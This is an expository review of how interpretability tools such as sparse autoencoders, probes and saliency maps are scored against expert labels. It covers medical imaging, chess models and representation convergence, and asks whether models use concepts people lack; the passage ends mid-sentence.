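# Checking interpretability tools against expert labels when a model may use concepts people lack

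## How interpretability tools are checked against human labels

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out what a neural network has learned and how it reaches its outputs. A network stores what it has learned in millions or billions of unnamed numbers, so researchers build tools that pick out patterns in the network's activity and attach a meaning to each. They usually check whether those meanings are right by comparing the tool's output with labels that people have made.

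A typical example is *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025), which studied Mammo-CLIP, a network trained on pairs of mammograms and radiology reports. Nakka split the network's activity into 16,384 patterns, or features, and picked the ten that were most active on images with suspicious calcification (small calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer). Nakka then laid a heatmap of each feature over the boxes that radiologists had drawn around the calcifications. Seven of the ten were strongly active inside the boxes, and Nakka concluded that the tool had found something clinically meaningful. Another of the ten, number 15699, was active on a patch of background whether or not the image contained calcification. Nakka counted it as spurious and as a sign that the network relies partly on things unrelated to the disease.

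This check depends on the boxes, which come from a Vietnamese collection of 5,000 mammography exams described in *VinDr-Mammo* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). Two radiologists read each exam independently, and a more senior third settled any disagreement. The three had an average of 19 years' experience. To save time, they drew boxes only around findings that looked suspicious or needed follow-up and left benign ones unmarked, so a feature that fires on a harmless calcification fires outside the boxes.

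The method of comparison can also change which concept's features appear to match the labels better. Judged by eye, the calcification features lined up with the radiologists' boxes better than the features for masses (lumps) did. Nakka also scored the overlap by turning the hottest 5% of each heatmap into a rectangle. The rectangle counted as a match if its intersection with the radiologists' box was at least a quarter of the area the two covered together. On the resulting scale from 0 to 1, the ten mass features average about 0.17 and the ten calcification features about 0.11, which reverses the order found by eye.

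### What the tools produce

A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that a tool picks out as meaningful. Nakka's features came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a few active features chosen from a large set. Let x be the activity at one spot in the image, in this case a list of 2,048 numbers. The SAE turns x into a longer list z, with 16,384 entries, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

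z = ReLU(Ex)

x̂ = Dz

E and D are tables of numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. Training adjusts E and D to make this quantity small:

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of z)

The first term grows as the rebuilt x̂ differs more from the original. The second grows when z has many nonzero entries or large ones, so training drives most entries to zero, and λ sets the strength of this effect. Each entry of z is one feature, which "fires" when it is above zero. Researchers use SAEs because a single unit of the original network often responds to several unrelated things, and they hope each SAE feature will respond to only one.

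The SAE is trained without labels such as "calcification", so its features have only numbers, and their names must come from another source.

A saliency map scores each pixel or word in a single input by how much it is supposed to have influenced the model's output. To build a probe, researchers choose a concept, collect examples that people have labelled with it, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the network's internal activity. If the classifier succeeds, that activity contains information about the concept, though the network may not use it. A probe can find only concepts that somebody thought to label. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that methods with a fixed list of concepts may miss new representations that the model has learned on its own.

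### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers can count how often a feature and a label coincide on the same set of examples. Suppose 40 of 1,000 mammograms show calcification, and radiologists have marked all 40. A feature fires on 50 of the mammograms, including 30 of the marked ones.

Precision is the share of the feature's firings that carry the label: 30 out of 50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of labelled cases on which the feature fires: 30 out of 40, or 0.75. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

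F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a feature can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. A feature that fired on all 1,000 images would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.04. The ordinary average of the two is 0.52, but F1 is about 0.08.

In this example the 20 firings without a label are real mistakes, because the labels are complete by assumption.

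### Three ways of using human judgement

People can mark the part of an image or text that matters, and researchers then compare a saliency map with the marks. People can also label examples with concepts, and researchers then look for features that match the labels. Or people can inspect a feature, or a written description of it, and judge it directly.

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced a simple test for saliency maps called the pointing game. The tester takes a photograph that contains a dog, computes the saliency map for "dog", and finds the map's highest point. If that point falls inside an outline that people have drawn around a dog, or within 15 pixels of it, the map scores a hit. Otherwise it scores a miss. Accuracy is the share of hits in each category, averaged over the categories. On one standard collection of photographs,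 the best method reached 85.1%, while always pointing at the centre of the picture scored 69.5%. On harder pictures, which had small objects and something else in the scene that could be confused with them, the figures were 72.3% and 42.6%. The same kind of comparison works for text, where annotators highlight words instead of outlining objects.

In one picture in that paper, the map for a sink highlights the faucet, and Zhang and colleagues list this as a failure. In another, the map for the word "father" mostly highlights a child, and they suggest that the classifier's concept of a father may depend on a child being in the picture. The sink case looks similar. If the classifier recognises sinks by their faucets, the map is correct about the classifier, even though it counts as an error in the pointing game. A map can therefore match what the network computes but not what people expect,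 or the reverse.

Network Dissection, a method Bau and colleagues published in 2017, compared the regions where single units of an image classifier fired with regions that people had outlined and labelled as objects, parts, textures and so on. It named each unit after the concept it overlapped with most, provided the overlap was large enough. SAE studies apply the same idea to features instead of units. For example, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matches features to human-annotated concepts by their F1 scores.

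In a November 2026 study of prostate cancer, pathologists' labels gave names to 69 of the 2,048 features in an SAE. Pathologists grade this cancer by the architecture of its glands, and assign each region of tumour a "Gleason pattern" of 3, 4 or 5. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, first trained the SAE on biopsies without any labels for gland structure. They then continued training on 812 tissue samples in which three pathologists had each outlined nine kinds of structure, so that small groups of features came to predict how many of the three had marked a given spot. For three of the nine kinds, the pathologists had agreed on too few spots to model them reliably. The 69 named features correspond to the other six kinds, and the remaining 1,979 features stayed unnamed.

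Zafeiriou and colleagues tested whether the unnamed features affect grading, using a second network that reads all 2,048 features to assign the grades. Setting the named features for pattern 3 to zero removed 97.6% of that network's pattern 3 calls. The equivalent figure was 89.9% for pattern 5 but only 48.7% for pattern 4. Because about half the pattern 4 calls remained, the researchers infer that part of the evidence for pattern 4 sits in unnamed features. Some of that evidence may well be familiar to pathologists. Glomeruloid glands, for example, belong to pattern 4 but never got features of their own, and they were one of the three kinds that pathologists had marked too rarely. Nobody has worked out how much evidence is left after that, or whether a pathologist would recognise it.

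When people judge features directly, they usually work from a description of the feature. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of a medical search system, five medical experts read a feature's description and a passage of text, then estimated whether the feature would fire on the passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages, with three missed firings and no false alarms. This is a good result, but the tested features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so it provides little evidence about the others.

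Human ratings can also be expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowd workers to compare five methods of explaining units in vision networks. A naive version of the study would have cost an estimated $108,000. Selecting the images more carefully and combining the ratings with Bayes' rule reduced the cost to $720. Many researchers save even more by using a large language model in place of human raters.

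In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from MAIRA-2, a network that writes reports on chest X-rays. GPT-4o compared samples on which a feature fired strongly with samples on which it did not, and described the difference. A language model then used the description to predict whether the feature would fire on new samples, and the F1 of its predictions was the feature's score. Of 16,384 features, 288 (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and about 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, roughly the score expected from guessing. Low yields are common with this kind of method. Feldhus and Kopf report that in an earlier attempt to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, about 1,000 of 307,200 scored 0.8 or more.

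Some of the 46% may be meaningful features, because a low score has other possible causes. GPT-4o may have described a good feature poorly. It also worked from text alone, because Bouzid and colleagues had reason to doubt that it could read chest X-rays, whereas MAIRA-2 takes in the images too. A feature that tracks something visible in the X-ray but absent from the text could easily score as low as a meaningless one.

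### Why the field relies on people

Researchers who build a cancer classifier can count its errors because they know which patients had cancer. Checking an explanation of a network in the same way would require a correct account of what the network computes, which is what the interpretability tool is supposed to provide. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, identifies this lack of a ground truth as one of the field's basic difficulties.

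Researchers began testing explanations on people partly to make evaluation more rigorous. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers mostly relied on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation. At the most demanding level, experts use the explanation in their real work, as when doctors make diagnoses with its help. At the second, lay people do simplified tasks, such as predicting a model's output from the explanation. At the least demanding level, a formal measure such as sparsity replaces human judgement. But Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such measures most appropriate where experiments with people had already validated them, so even this level depends indirectly on human judgement.

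Their definition of interpretability, the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", has the same tendency. Asking humans is plainly the right way to measure that ability, and a feature that nobody understands fails the test by definition. Problems arise when researchers use the same score to judge whether the tool has found something the network really uses.

The phrase "gold standard" makes it easy to confuse a narrow use of human judgment with a broader one. Dembinsky and colleagues apply it to human evaluation for one purpose, finding out how well explanations help people. Klotz and colleagues apply it to the assessment of interpretability in general, with human-annotated concepts as a practical measure of it. Dembinsky and colleagues also point out that a person who sees a heatmap that looks wrong cannot tell whether the tool has failed or the network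 really does rely on the wrong part of the input.

In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) extracted features from several kinds of clinical data, including abdominal CT scans and the text of radiology reports, and kept those that predicted at least one later disease. A language model then described each feature from patients' records and had to use its description to sort new patients with at least 75% accuracy. It succeeded for 88.6% of the features from report text and 52.5% of the features from scans, which it had to describe using radiology reports alone.

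Feature I76 was among the failures, but it predicted sepsis and other infections, so radiologists opened the scans on which it was most active. They saw severely distended loops of bowel, full of fluid. They recognised this easily, but the reports did not consistently mention it, so a score based on reports had failed to distinguish I76 from features that track nothing. The mistake was found because I76 happened to predict something doctors care about. The same process might miss a feature that is just as real if people overlook what it tracks even when they look at the image.

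## What counts as an unfamiliar concept

An unfamiliar concept is a pattern that a model uses but that the relevant experts do not recognise or name at the time of labelling. Not every unlabelled concept is unfamiliar. For example, the distended bowel behind feature I76 does not count because radiologists know it well.

### What machines represent and what people represent

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) uses M for the set of everything a machine represents and H for the set of everything people represent. Unfamiliar concepts lie in M − H, which contains what only the machine represents. The overlap, M ∩ H, contains what both represent, and Schut and colleagues criticize most interpretability research for looking only there.

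Scoring against labels introduces another set, the label set L. People write the labels, so L is a subset of H, usually a very small one. A feature that matches nothing in L may track a concept that people know but didn't label, a concept in M − H, or no concept at all. Its F1 score can be equally low in all three cases.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" to separate concepts from noise. "Knowledge" means the information helps to solve a task, and "unit" means it contains nothing irrelevant. Someone who learns what a beak is, for example, can use that knowledge to identify birds. They check whether a second agent can learn the concept and use it to do better at a task. This check rules out random patterns, but it would also rule out a real regularity that no other agent managed to learn. They also search only for concepts that the network stores as a direction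 in its activity, and they accept that this may miss some.

H depends on whose knowledge counts, and when. A concept that grandmasters learn this year drops out of M − H even if the machine doesn't change. Membership is also a matter of degree. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a language network, later known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, prefer to write "sentiment" with a subscript M, as a reminder that the machine's version probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has worked out.

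### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

**Known but not listed.** An X-ray beam can pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front. Radiologists know the difference well, but lists of disease labels don't include it. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* analysed 112,104 chest X-rays and found that front-to-back images had more than three times the odds of a "consolidation" label (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Training on such labels therefore rewards a network for tracking the beam's direction. A feature that tracks it will match no disease on the list, but would match a label for beam direction if one were added.

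**People can perceive some concepts that their language has no word for.** One example Hewitt and colleagues give of a thought that is awkward to express without the right word is the Dutch "gezelligheid", roughly the warmth and cosiness of being in good company. English speakers can presumably feel it at a dinner with friends, and could probably sort evenings that had it from those that didn't. But an annotator with a list of English labels would have to split it between "cosy" and "friendly". For such concepts, people need a new word or a task that lets them sort examples without naming anything.

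People can learn some concepts they don't yet perceive. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts missing from human play from the chess program AlphaZero, and four top grandmasters got better at finding the corresponding moves after studying examples. A more famous possible example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised Lee and the commentators. According to Hewitt and colleagues, nobody has yet understood the general concept behind the move, so it is hard to say whether people could learn it.

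Hewitt and colleagues' best candidates for concepts beyond human learning are adversarial examples, such as a prompt in which one apparently meaningless word drastically changes a model's answer. They expect that people will never be able to reason about these, but this would be hard to confirm, because a failure to learn may only mean that the teaching was poor. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model could teach its own concepts in conversation, by keeping track of what the student knows and introducing ideas just beyond it. Their example of a chess tutor is hypothetical, and they warn that the approach is poorly suited to high-stakes checks if the model might be deceptive. Any judgement that a concept is beyond human learning is provisional until someone has seriously tried to teach it.

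### Whether machine concepts need new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and they treat interpretability as a problem of communication between the two. People who need to discuss a new idea often coin a word for it. A good word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative, and it combines with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat". They think researchers should coin words for machine concepts too, partly because a new word doesn't tempt people to assume the concept is a human one.

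Their method adds a word w to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word by a list of numbers, its embedding, and training changes only the embedding of w:

minimise over E_w the average of loss(x, y_c, y_r)

Here x is a prompt that contains w, y_c is an answer that fits the intended meaning, and y_r is one that does not. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever w is absent.

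Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Gemma, an open language model from Google. For the "length" word, they asked for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. Ordinary Gemma never met the limits on their test questions, but with the new word in the prompt it met them much more often. For the "diversity" word, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. A uniformly random guesser has a 69% chance of guessing right within ten tries. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% after 100 tries. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

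Both words carry a human concept into a machine, so neither experiment tests whether English can describe concepts in M − H. A third word carries a concept from the machine to people. It stands for what Gemma rates as a "good" answer, and the researchers trained it on the answers Gemma had scored highest and lowest among its own. When prompted for an extremely "good" answer in this sense, Gemma produced text that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for an extremely "not good" one. The difference is modest, and Hewitt and colleagues described the result in ordinary English, saying that the tiramisu recipe they looked at was effusive and used rich language.

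One objection is that a longer description in existing words could replace a new word. They largely concede this, but reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and don't combine well. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by three of the same researchers and a fourth, gives the objection some support. The researchers trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's default behaviour and the training examples. The researchers then questioned Gemma about what each word meant, had a stronger model condense the replies into a description, and put this description into the prompt instead of the word. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap. But all seven were already human concepts, so it is not very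 surprising that English could describe them.

Two other results from this follow-up fit the original position better. One concept was "answers that a stronger model, Gemini, finds more probable", which is much closer to a machine's own concept. Showing Gemma five examples produced such an answer 28% of the time, and a trained word raised this to 67%. In the other result, Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant "single-sentence". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been given the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. Brevity is familiar and only its connection with "lack" is strange, so the label "brief" would still fit the behaviour, but a person judging "lack" as an explanation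 would probably mark it wrong.

### Race in medical images

The best-known evidence that networks can pick up what experts do not see comes from *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), in which Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They used three collections of more than 220,000 chest X-rays each, along with smaller sets of CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a network scores a random patient from a group higher than a random patient outside it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

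For Black patients, the chest X-ray networks reached 0.94 to 0.99 on new images from the same collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other two collections. Gichoya and colleagues then tested the obvious explanations. Body-mass index alone gave 0.55, disease labels gave at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. No single region of the image was responsible either, since the networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. Networks also kept their accuracy on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

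Gichoya and colleagues report no test in which radiologists tried to guess race from the images, let alone practised with feedback. They describe the idea that people can't do this as a "widely held, but tacit, belief" among radiologists. The belief is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether people could learn to detect the signal.

Later researchers have traced parts of the signal to things people can name. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites a study that recovered race from a histogram of grey levels, which counts the pixels at each brightness and discards all shapes. It also cites evidence that the patient's position relative to the X-ray beam contributes a good deal. *RadDiff* (2026) used a tool that describes in words how sets of images differ, and attributed the separation of White and Asian patients largely to non-biological confounders.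 In heart MRI, the heatmaps in *An investigation into the causes of race bias* mostly highlighted areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin. In ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race prediction was weaker, carried over poorly between hospitals, and seemed to rely on known confounders.

Beam position and body fat are known concepts that the expert labels don't list. A radiologist is unlikely to read a brightness histogram by eye, but anyone can plot one, so people could probably learn to use that part of the signal. It is still unclear how much of the signal would remain if researchers removed all such cues.

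Networks also do not necessarily use everything they can learn. Gichoya and colleagues showed that medical images contain information about race by training networks to predict it. They also suggested that diagnostic models appear to use this information, but *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* points out that this does not follow from the ability to learn it. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports that a network built to predict race from mammograms reached an AUC of 0.95, while networks first trained to estimate breast density and then adapted to predict race reached only 0.79 to 0.83. The study by Gichoya and colleagues is therefore strong evidence that medical images contain regularities experts overlook, but weaker evidence that a feature in an ordinary diagnostic network will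 track one.

### Chess concepts in early and late layers

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human concepts inside a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. The network has 18 layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The researchers chose six concepts from a standard collection of 1,500 labelled positions, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). They also built a set of 240 positions, 40 for each concept, labelled by experts rated above 2200. These positions came from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless.

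The researchers then trained probes to detect each concept from the activity in layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. In the early layers, their best method was right about 80–85% of the time on well-defined concepts. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, where guessing would score 50% on an even split. Accuracy also fell when they trained the probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960. For knight outposts, it dropped from 83.6% to 72.4%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the layers that produce winning play drift towards "alien representations".

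This goes further than the evidence allows, because a probe can fail for more ordinary reasons. The network may have dropped the information. For example, once an open file has raised the score of a rook move, later layers may need only the score. Or the information may still be there in a form the probes cannot read. Two of the three kinds of probe could detect only linear patterns, and they read only one of the 79 positions in the network's input sequence, the one for the chosen move.

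The third kind of probe read all 79 and allowed some nonlinearity, but its results are a good illustration of the problem. It computes

S(R) = σ(v₂ · ReLU(Rᵀv₁ + b₁) + b₂)

where R is the table of activity, v₁ gives each of the 79 positions a weight, v₂ weights the resulting numbers, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If v₁ puts all its weight on the chosen move and b₁ is large enough for ReLU to change nothing, the formula reduces to logistic regression, one of the two linear methods. So this probe could in principle match logistic regression. In fact it scored 12 to 17 percentage points lower on every concept in ordinary chess. The information was there, and training failed to find it. Something similar happened with medical images in *SHORTKIT-ML*, where probes missed race in every set of chest X-ray representations while methods based on clustering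 and fairness measures flagged it.

Evidence from another chess network suggests that human concepts still apply in late layers. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which moves each layer of Leela Chess Zero would favour if it were the last. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The late layers had shifted towards moves that score well on human-designed measures of safety, such as protecting one's own king. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles in which it had previously abandoned the winning move. Researchers can therefore use familiar concepts to describe and partly control what late layers do, at least in this network. Sandmann and colleagues add that the network probably also has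 features that do not correspond neatly to human-designed measures.

### The case for convergence

If capable systems end up with much the same concepts as people, M − H is small, and a feature without a label is more likely to be noise or a concept the list left out. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued for a view of this kind, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different learners will arrive at the same high-level summaries of the world because of how the world is structured. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even between image models and text models.

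Whether models grow more alike as they get larger depends partly on how one measures likeness. One method finds each item's k nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many the two models share. Others, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the overall arrangement of all the items. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score higher on such measures without being more alike. For two unrelated models, the expected neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items. With 10 neighbours and 1,000 items, that is about 1%, whatever the size of the model. The chance level of CKA instead grows roughly with d/n, where d is the width of the representation, so wider models score higher even when they are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer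 models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances to score high by luck.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items in one model many times and counting only similarity above what shuffling produced. The trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared, but shared neighbours remained. They conclude that models converge on which things are close to which, but not on a common global structure. Their conclusion may be too pessimistic, since *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the correction for picking the best layers can remove a global trend, and leaves global convergence an open question.

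Other recent work disagrees about what the similarity means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", even between models and the human brain, but finds no consensus on what they converge to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones (CKA of 0.864 against 0.612). Much of the similarity may therefore come from shared architecture. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models grouped concepts from the same topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that looked different, so the similarity seems to reflect shared statistics of text more than a shared grasp of meaning.

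For human labels, the convergence that matters is between models and people. Even strong convergence between models would not make M − H small, because models could converge on concepts that people do not have. The word "lack" worked as a request for brevity in both Gemma and Gemini, and several kinds of network could detect the race signal at several hospitals.

Human and model concepts clearly overlap to some extent. Imel and Zaslavsky, in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, had language models repeatedly learn and pass on artificial systems of colour names. Starting from random systems, the models moved towards an efficient balance of simplicity and informativeness, as human languages do, though only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of solutions found among people. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with human data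 from classic psychology experiments, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories such as birds and furniture. They grouped the items by their representations in each model and scored the groups' match with the human categories from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers.

Agreement was much weaker within categories. People regard a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, and Shani and colleagues checked whether "robin" was also closer to "bird" in the models' representations. For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. Distance between word representations is only one possible measure, and Inbar (2025) cites an earlier study in which image classifiers' confidence did correlate with human judgements of typicality. But using SAE features does not seem to help. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*,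 repeated the comparison using the overlap between the sets of SAE features active for each item. This measure recovered human categories and typicality no better than the original representations had.

Both comparisons start with categories that people already have, and Shani and colleagues even set the number of groups to match the number of human categories. These comparisons can estimate how much of H a model shares, but a category that only the model uses would show up only as disagreement.

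## Features for which the label set has no name

A tool may find a feature that a network uses but that matches no concept in the label set. The effect of this vocabulary gap on the tool's grade depends on how researchers calculate the grade.

Suppose a label set has 60 concepts and tool A finds 100 features, 60 of which match one concept each. Tool B finds the same 100 features and 100 more real features, all for concepts missing from the list. Some studies average the F1 score of the best-matching feature for each listed concept. If none of B's extra features matches a listed concept better, A and B get the same average. Other studies report the share of features that match some listed concept, which is 60% for A but only 30% for B (60 of 200). In this case, the extra features leave the first score unchanged and halve the second, exactly as they would if they were noise.

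Often the label set contains a concept that is similar to the feature's but narrower or broader. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show dogs. A feature that fires only on the 25 photographs of spaniels has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25 for "dog", so its F1 is 0.40. A feature that fires on all 400 photographs of animals has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, which gives the same F1. Both features detect their own concepts perfectly but score poorly against the label "dog".

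### Averages over a list of concepts

Board games provide an unusually clean example of the per-concept average. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on two small language models that had learned chess and Othello from written lists of moves. A computer can work out the position from the moves, so the labels contain no mistakes. The main chess list had 768 properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, such as a white knight on f3. Their "coverage" score is:

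coverage = average over all listed properties of (the highest F1 of any feature for that property)

The best chess SAE scored 0.48. A feature for anything outside the list affects this score only by chance. Karvonen and colleagues also scored the SAEs on a list of strategic properties, such as pins, which they chose from their own knowledge of chess and from earlier research. They acknowledge that their lists may leave out relevant concepts.

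*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a list can also contain concepts the model barely represents. Even an excellent SAE would get low coverage on such a list. That doesn't explain the coverage of 0.48, because probes trained on the same chess properties reached 0.98.

Granularity is probably part of the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues noticed that some features track a common arrangement of several pieces. If the arrangement includes a knight on f3, the feature predicts that knight with high precision but low recall, because the knight can also stand there in many other arrangements. They therefore calculated a "board reconstruction" score, which takes all the features with a precision of at least 0.95 for a property and predicts the property whenever any of them fires. The best chess SAE scored 0.85 on this. Granularity doesn't explain the whole rise from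 0.48 to 0.85, though. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a later study of an Othello model, notes that coverage weights every property equally while reconstruction pools all the squares, so common placements count for more.

### The share of features that match something

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the units of image classifiers with a list of 1,197 visual concepts. They warn that a unit will score badly if it tracks a human concept missing from their list, and one of their experiments shows how often this happened. For each unit in a network that recognises places, they compared the name from the list with a name that people had written freely. In the lowest layer, raters agreed with the freely written names for 57 of the 96 units. For these 57 units, a second group of raters accepted 82% of the freely written names but only 37% of the names from the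 list. In the highest layer tested, the figures were 91% and 71%. Low layers mostly track simple visual patterns, and the list had only 47 textures and 11 colours, compared with 584 objects and 468 scenes. People had already named these patterns, so the gap consisted of familiar concepts missing from the list.

According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), only a small fraction of units passed the threshold for matching a concept, even in the network with the best results, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit.

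Such shares are hard to interpret, as a biological example shows. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. For each feature, Kendiukhov tested whether the 20 most strongly associated genes overlapped with any entry in five biological databases more than expected by chance. They did for 52.4% of Geneformer's 82,525 features and 31.0% of scGPT's 24,527. In Geneformer, the share fell from 58.6% in the first layer to 45.4% in a middle layer, then partly recovered. Kendiukhov suggests that the middle layers perform more abstract computations, which no single database entry describes. This may be right, but the share would also dip if those layers had more meaningless features or if the databases were incomplete.

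The share can also depend heavily on how often features fire. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied AlphaEarth, a Google model that summarises satellite data for every 10-metre square of land. They compared SAE features with maps of 20 groups of concepts, such as water and cropland. In one SAE, 80% of the 672 working features matched none of the groups. A match required an AUC of at least 0.65, and for a feature that is simply on or off:

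AUC = 0.5 + 0.5 × (share of the concept's pixels where it fires − share of other pixels where it fires)

To reach 0.65, the difference in brackets must be at least 0.30. The average feature fired on only 1.6% of pixels. A feature that perfectly detected one type of forest would therefore score below 0.65 unless that type made up at least 30% of all forest. Benson and colleagues conclude that the count mainly reflects how specific sparse features are. An SAE with a random dictionary gave almost the same result.

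Three hand-picked features seem more specific than any label on the maps. All three were active mainly on woody vegetation, but in different parts of the world. Of the 2,000 patches of land where one feature was most active, 80% had a tropical rainforest climate. For another, 91% had a subarctic or continental climate. These features could represent real types of vegetation that the maps combine into one class. But randomly chosen compact areas of forest of the same size matched the climate maps about as well, so the features may only represent geographic regions.

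### Matching a group of features to one label

Klotz and colleagues developed a score that allows for features finer than the labels. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2. They used two collections of photographs, CUB and COCO. CUB has 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species and labels for 312 attributes, such as a striped breast. COCO has pictures of everyday scenes and labels for 80 kinds of object.

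Their method first turns each feature into a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every image on which it fires at all. It deliberately ignores how strongly the feature fires, because they think a feature whose strength distinguishes several concepts has not separated those concepts properly.

The simplest way to match is one-to-one, where each attribute gets the feature with the highest F1. The alternative builds a group of features for each attribute, one at a time:

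1. Start with all the images that have the attribute's label.
2. Choose the feature that best fits these images.
3. Remove the images on which that feature fires, and choose the feature that best fits those that remain.
4. Keep adding features in this way until the F1 of the whole group stops improving or the group has three members. The group fires whenever any member fires.

To choose each feature, they recommend a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision P than to recall R:

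F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

In the dog example, the spaniel feature scores 0.63 on this measure and the animal feature 0.29, so the method can start with spaniels and add other breeds. If the dogs belonged to four equally common breeds, each with a feature that detected it perfectly, one feature would get an F1 of 0.40 and a group of three would get 0.86.

Groups like this don't help when features are broader than the label. Klotz and colleagues motivate the method with a striped belly, for which one feature might track stripes and another the belly. A group that fires on stripes *or* a belly will also fire on many birds without a striped belly, so detecting the attribute would require both features to fire at once. (One formula in the paper does use "and" here, but the algorithm and the test with edited images both use "or".) In their results, three of the four images that most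 strongly activated the group matched to "orange upperparts" showed birds that were orange underneath. The group seems to track orange plumage anywhere on the bird.

The MATCHScore is the average F1 of these groups over all the attributes. Larger SAEs have more features to choose from and so more lucky matches. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE:

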